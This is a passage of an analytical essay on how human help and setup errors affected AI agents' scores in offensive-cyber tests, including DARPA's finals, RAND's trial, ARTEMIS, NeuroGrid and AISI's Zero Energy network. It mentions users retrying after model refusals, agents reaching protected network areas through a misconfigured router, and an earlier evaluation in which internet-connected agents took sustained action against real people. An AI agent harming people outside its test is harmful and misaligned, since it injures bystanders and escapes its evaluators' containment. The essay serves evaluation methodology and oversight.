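The agent's developers then worked with it on the five challenges it had failed and solved two of them, which was enough for first place. In one of the two, the agent had used its whole budget trying to run a program that needed a display on a machine without one. A person told it to study the program without running it, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested that it look at more of the code. DARPA's isolation would have prevented all three interventions, two of which were advice and one a repair to the agent's working environment.

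The extra 800 points can't all be credited to the hints, because the agent also got another attempt and the researchers did not report how it would have done on a retry without hints. Since the developers retried only the failures, the score could only rise. The 2017 HaCRS experiment was a fairer test in this respect, because it ran one system on the same programs with and without people. The hints also came from the agent's own developers, who presumably knew how it behaved better than an ordinary user would.

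The CTFriend records show that a person working with an AI may contribute very little. Before the contest, most participants expected to work by trial and error with the assistant, but they most often handed it the whole challenge. They rejected fewer than 1% of the commands it suggested and typically returned the output 23 seconds later. The challenge author, who reviewed some of the records, thought such users were mainly an interface between the AI and the computer. Users with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with less.

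Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompting often held people back more than the model did, while the agents avoided this problem by prompting themselves. That is plausible, but the agents also had different software, and the best ones could install tools and run commands directly, whereas CTFriend's users did much of that themselves. The contest had no control group working without AI, so it can't show whether CTFriend improved or worsened people's performance.

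### A randomised trial, then a rerun by agents

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial by RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people worked on three simulated multi-stage attacks. Half had access to AI models, and the other half, the control group, did not.

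AI access made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates. On the easiest attack, it raised the rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical experience, but almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without it. The models refused requests from half of the people with AI access, and 40% of those people had to follow up at least three times. The trial therefore tested models with their safeguards on, used by non-experts.

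Some of the same researchers later gave the challenges to Claude Code, running on two newer models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people in the trial had been given eight hours.

The rerun's much better result may not be due only to removing people, because the tools also changed. The models were newer, and Claude Code could run its own commands, while the participants had used chatbots. The researchers also still provided what they call minimal human oversight to work around processes that had hung.

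Freeing a stuck process gives an agent no hints about the challenge, but it can determine whether a run succeeds. Nobody restarted stalled systems in the DARPA finals, so a hung process in RAND's rerun might have counted as a failure under DARPA's rules.

The researchers also saw one model use progress that another model had already made on the same target, so it had a head start even though nobody had given it a hint. A fresh copy of the target for each run would have prevented this.

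### Professionals and agents on one network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ten professionals and several agents found flaws in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and could spend up to ten hours actively working. The agents used the same kind of starting machine as the professionals. The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, and tested two versions of it. They scored each flaw for technical difficulty and severity, then added up the points.

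| Participant | Total score | Share of findings that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 111.4 | 100% |
| ARTEMIS, several companies' models | 95.2 | 82% |
| Second-best professional | 90.0 | 100% |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 53.2 | 55% |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 25.4 | 100% |

Each version of ARTEMIS had one scored run, and Lin and colleagues say their samples were too small for statistical tests. ARTEMIS's second-place finish is therefore encouraging but could easily change if the test were repeated.

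Because the test ran on a live network with real users, a member of the research team watched each agent throughout and could stop it at any time, while the university's IT staff monitored the network. The researchers saw no unsafe or out-of-scope behaviour, so they presumably never had to stop an agent. But the IT staff also approved flagged actions that the network's defences would otherwise have blocked. These approvals were human help during the test, although they gave no hints about where to look. The main text doesn't give the number of approvals, so it is hard to say how much they affected the scores.

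The researchers measured hints separately. They chose four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and sent the GPT-5 version after each of them with five levels of hint and at most two hours per level. According to their table of results, it found three of the four with the strongest hints, two with medium hints and two with weak ones. It found none with only general information and one when told only which machine to examine. (The text and the table disagree about which hints led to one of the flaws.)

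With one attempt at each level, the exact order means little. But ARTEMIS found every flaw at least once, so Lin and colleagues conclude that its main weakness was recognising where a flaw might be, not carrying out the technical work. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports a similar result from ten laboratory challenges. Agents were highly proficient when directed to a task but had more trouble with a broader brief. AIxCC's harnesses also gave systems this kind of direction.

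### Contests where people oversaw the agents

NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest on the training platform Hack The Box, had far more participants. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-agent teams attempted at least one of the contest's 36 challenges. The AI teams completed challenges at a significantly higher rate.

Those teams had "human oversight in the loop", yet Tang and colleagues call NeuroGrid an AI-only contest. The overseers may have only started the agents, or they may have chosen targets and corrected mistakes. In its own report, Hack The Box emphasises how well people direct agents, check their output and use judgement on the hardest problems. The result is therefore better evidence of how people perform with agents than of how agents perform alone. Teams also chose which side to enter, so the two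 groups may have differed in skill.

Anthropic has entered Claude in contests against human teams. In one in June 2025, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges within an hour and rose to fourth place among about 180 teams. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. This slowdown suggests, but doesn't prove, that no expert was giving it ideas.

### The Zero Energy test network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built Zero Energy to imitate the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the institute's hardest test network, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI gave them nothing else except the objective of gaining administrator control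 of the network's research section.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. As recently as April 2026, the first model to finish AISI's earlier, weakly defended network had done so in only three of ten attempts.

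Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that successful runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. According to AISI, the models worked without human help, forming and testing hypotheses and building or repairing their own tools.

The models did get unplanned help from a misconfigured router, which let them reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the machines meant to block them. The people who set up the network had in effect removed a stage of the task before the runs began, so the results don't show that the models could have completed it, although they may well have been able to.

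GPT-5.6 Sol presumably faced the same router and still failed, so the better starting position created by the error was not enough by itself. Rerunning the two successful models with the router repaired would show how much the error contributed.

A record of human interventions would not have revealed this problem, because nobody intervened. Someone had to compare how the models had moved through the network with the intended design. Mistakes by organisers can also hurt a machine, as the mislabelled traffic records hurt Mayhem at DEF CON in 2016.

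AISI also made other conditions easier. It turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the publicly available versions can do. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack. One Windows security feature was off because it worked badly in the simulation. These choices limit what the test shows about attacks on real companies, but they don't affect whether the models worked alone.

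Zorz also reports that AISI expects a person steering the agent could improve the results. Zero Energy documents that no one steered the agent, but AISI did not test how steering would change the results.

AISI had recently changed how it isolates its tests, mainly to contain the agents, whereas DARPA wanted to prevent outside help. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during an earlier AISI evaluation. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. A closed connection both contains agents and blocks outside help, but live monitoring also puts someone in a position to intervene.

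### Newer agents on AIxCC challenges

Researchers have since run newer agents on the AIxCC challenges. *Code-Augur* (2026) introduces an agent of that name and compares it with Claude Code and Atlantis, the AIxCC winner, running each on models from both Anthropic and DeepSeek.

On average, Code-Augur found 34% to 63% more bugs in the AIxCC challenges than Claude Code and Atlantis. On bugs already known from the competition, it did about as well as Claude Code, and both beat Atlantis. Code-Augur found more than twice as many new bugs as either of the others. It found new bugs in 16 of 23 groups of challenges, compared with nine for Claude Code and five for Atlantis.

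Better models were part of the reason, but so was the design of the agent, which is human work done before a run. Across AIxCC and a second set of programs, Code-Augur on DeepSeek's model found more flaws on average than the other two agents did on Claude.

These figures don't show that Code-Augur would have won the 2025 final. Atlantis was the only finalist in the comparison, and its builders designed it for the conditions of the final. The known flaws are also a weaker test now, because a newer model's training data may include discussions of them. The new flaws are better evidence of ability, as the zero-days were in 2025.

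Budgets can skew such comparisons too. *PatchBench* (2026) tests how well general coding agents and the top three AIxCC systems, running on newer models, repair flaws. Most entries could spend up to $5 per task, but Atlantis could spend up to $20 because it runs four groups of agents at once, each with its own budget.

### Which guarantees each test offered

The table compares these tests with the two DARPA finals. "Builders locked out" also covers anyone else who could have helped the system during a run.

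| Test | Code frozen beforehand | Builders locked out | Network closed | Targets unseen | Run by a third party | Interventions logged and published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGC final, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| AIxCC final, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| University contest, agents alone | Unclear | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| ARTEMIS on a live network | Unclear | No | No | Probably | No | Partly |
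| RAND rerun with Claude Code | Unclear | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Partly |
| Zero Energy | Unclear | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Code-Augur on AIxCC challenges | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | Unclear |

None of the tests, including DARPA's, has a clear "yes" in the last column. The referees' pause to investigate Mayhem is known from a podcast, and the 2025 telemetry was incomplete. Tang and colleagues describe the interventions for one of the two extra solutions in detail, while RAND's researchers mention their oversight without listing each case. AISI disclosed its setup error, which is information readers need.

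Mayhem's builders could not reach it during the 2016 final, so readers don't have to trust them to believe that they left it alone. When builders can reach an agent, a claim that it worked alone depends on their word or on a good log, although the lack of a guarantee is not evidence that anybody helped.

RAND's rerun is good evidence of what a novice with an agent can do, because someone using Claude Code to attack a computer would also restart a stuck process. It is weaker evidence that the agent could work unattended, since nobody knows how the stuck runs would have ended.

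If the code isn't frozen, a successful run may be the last of several, with repairs in between, and a single repair can change the result as much as one did for Buttercup in the exhibition rounds. Familiar targets are a different problem, because people's answers may already be in the model or the agent's design. Locking everyone out during the run or logging what they do doesn't solve that problem.

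Developers who run their own tests can also decide which runs to report. Using an outside tester removes the temptation to report selectively, though the tester can still make mistakes, as AISI did with the router.

A published log of interventions would probably be the easiest guarantee to add. Lin and colleagues already had somebody watching every run, and AISI now monitors its evaluations in real time. Both could publish when a person acted, what that person did, and the agent's state just before.
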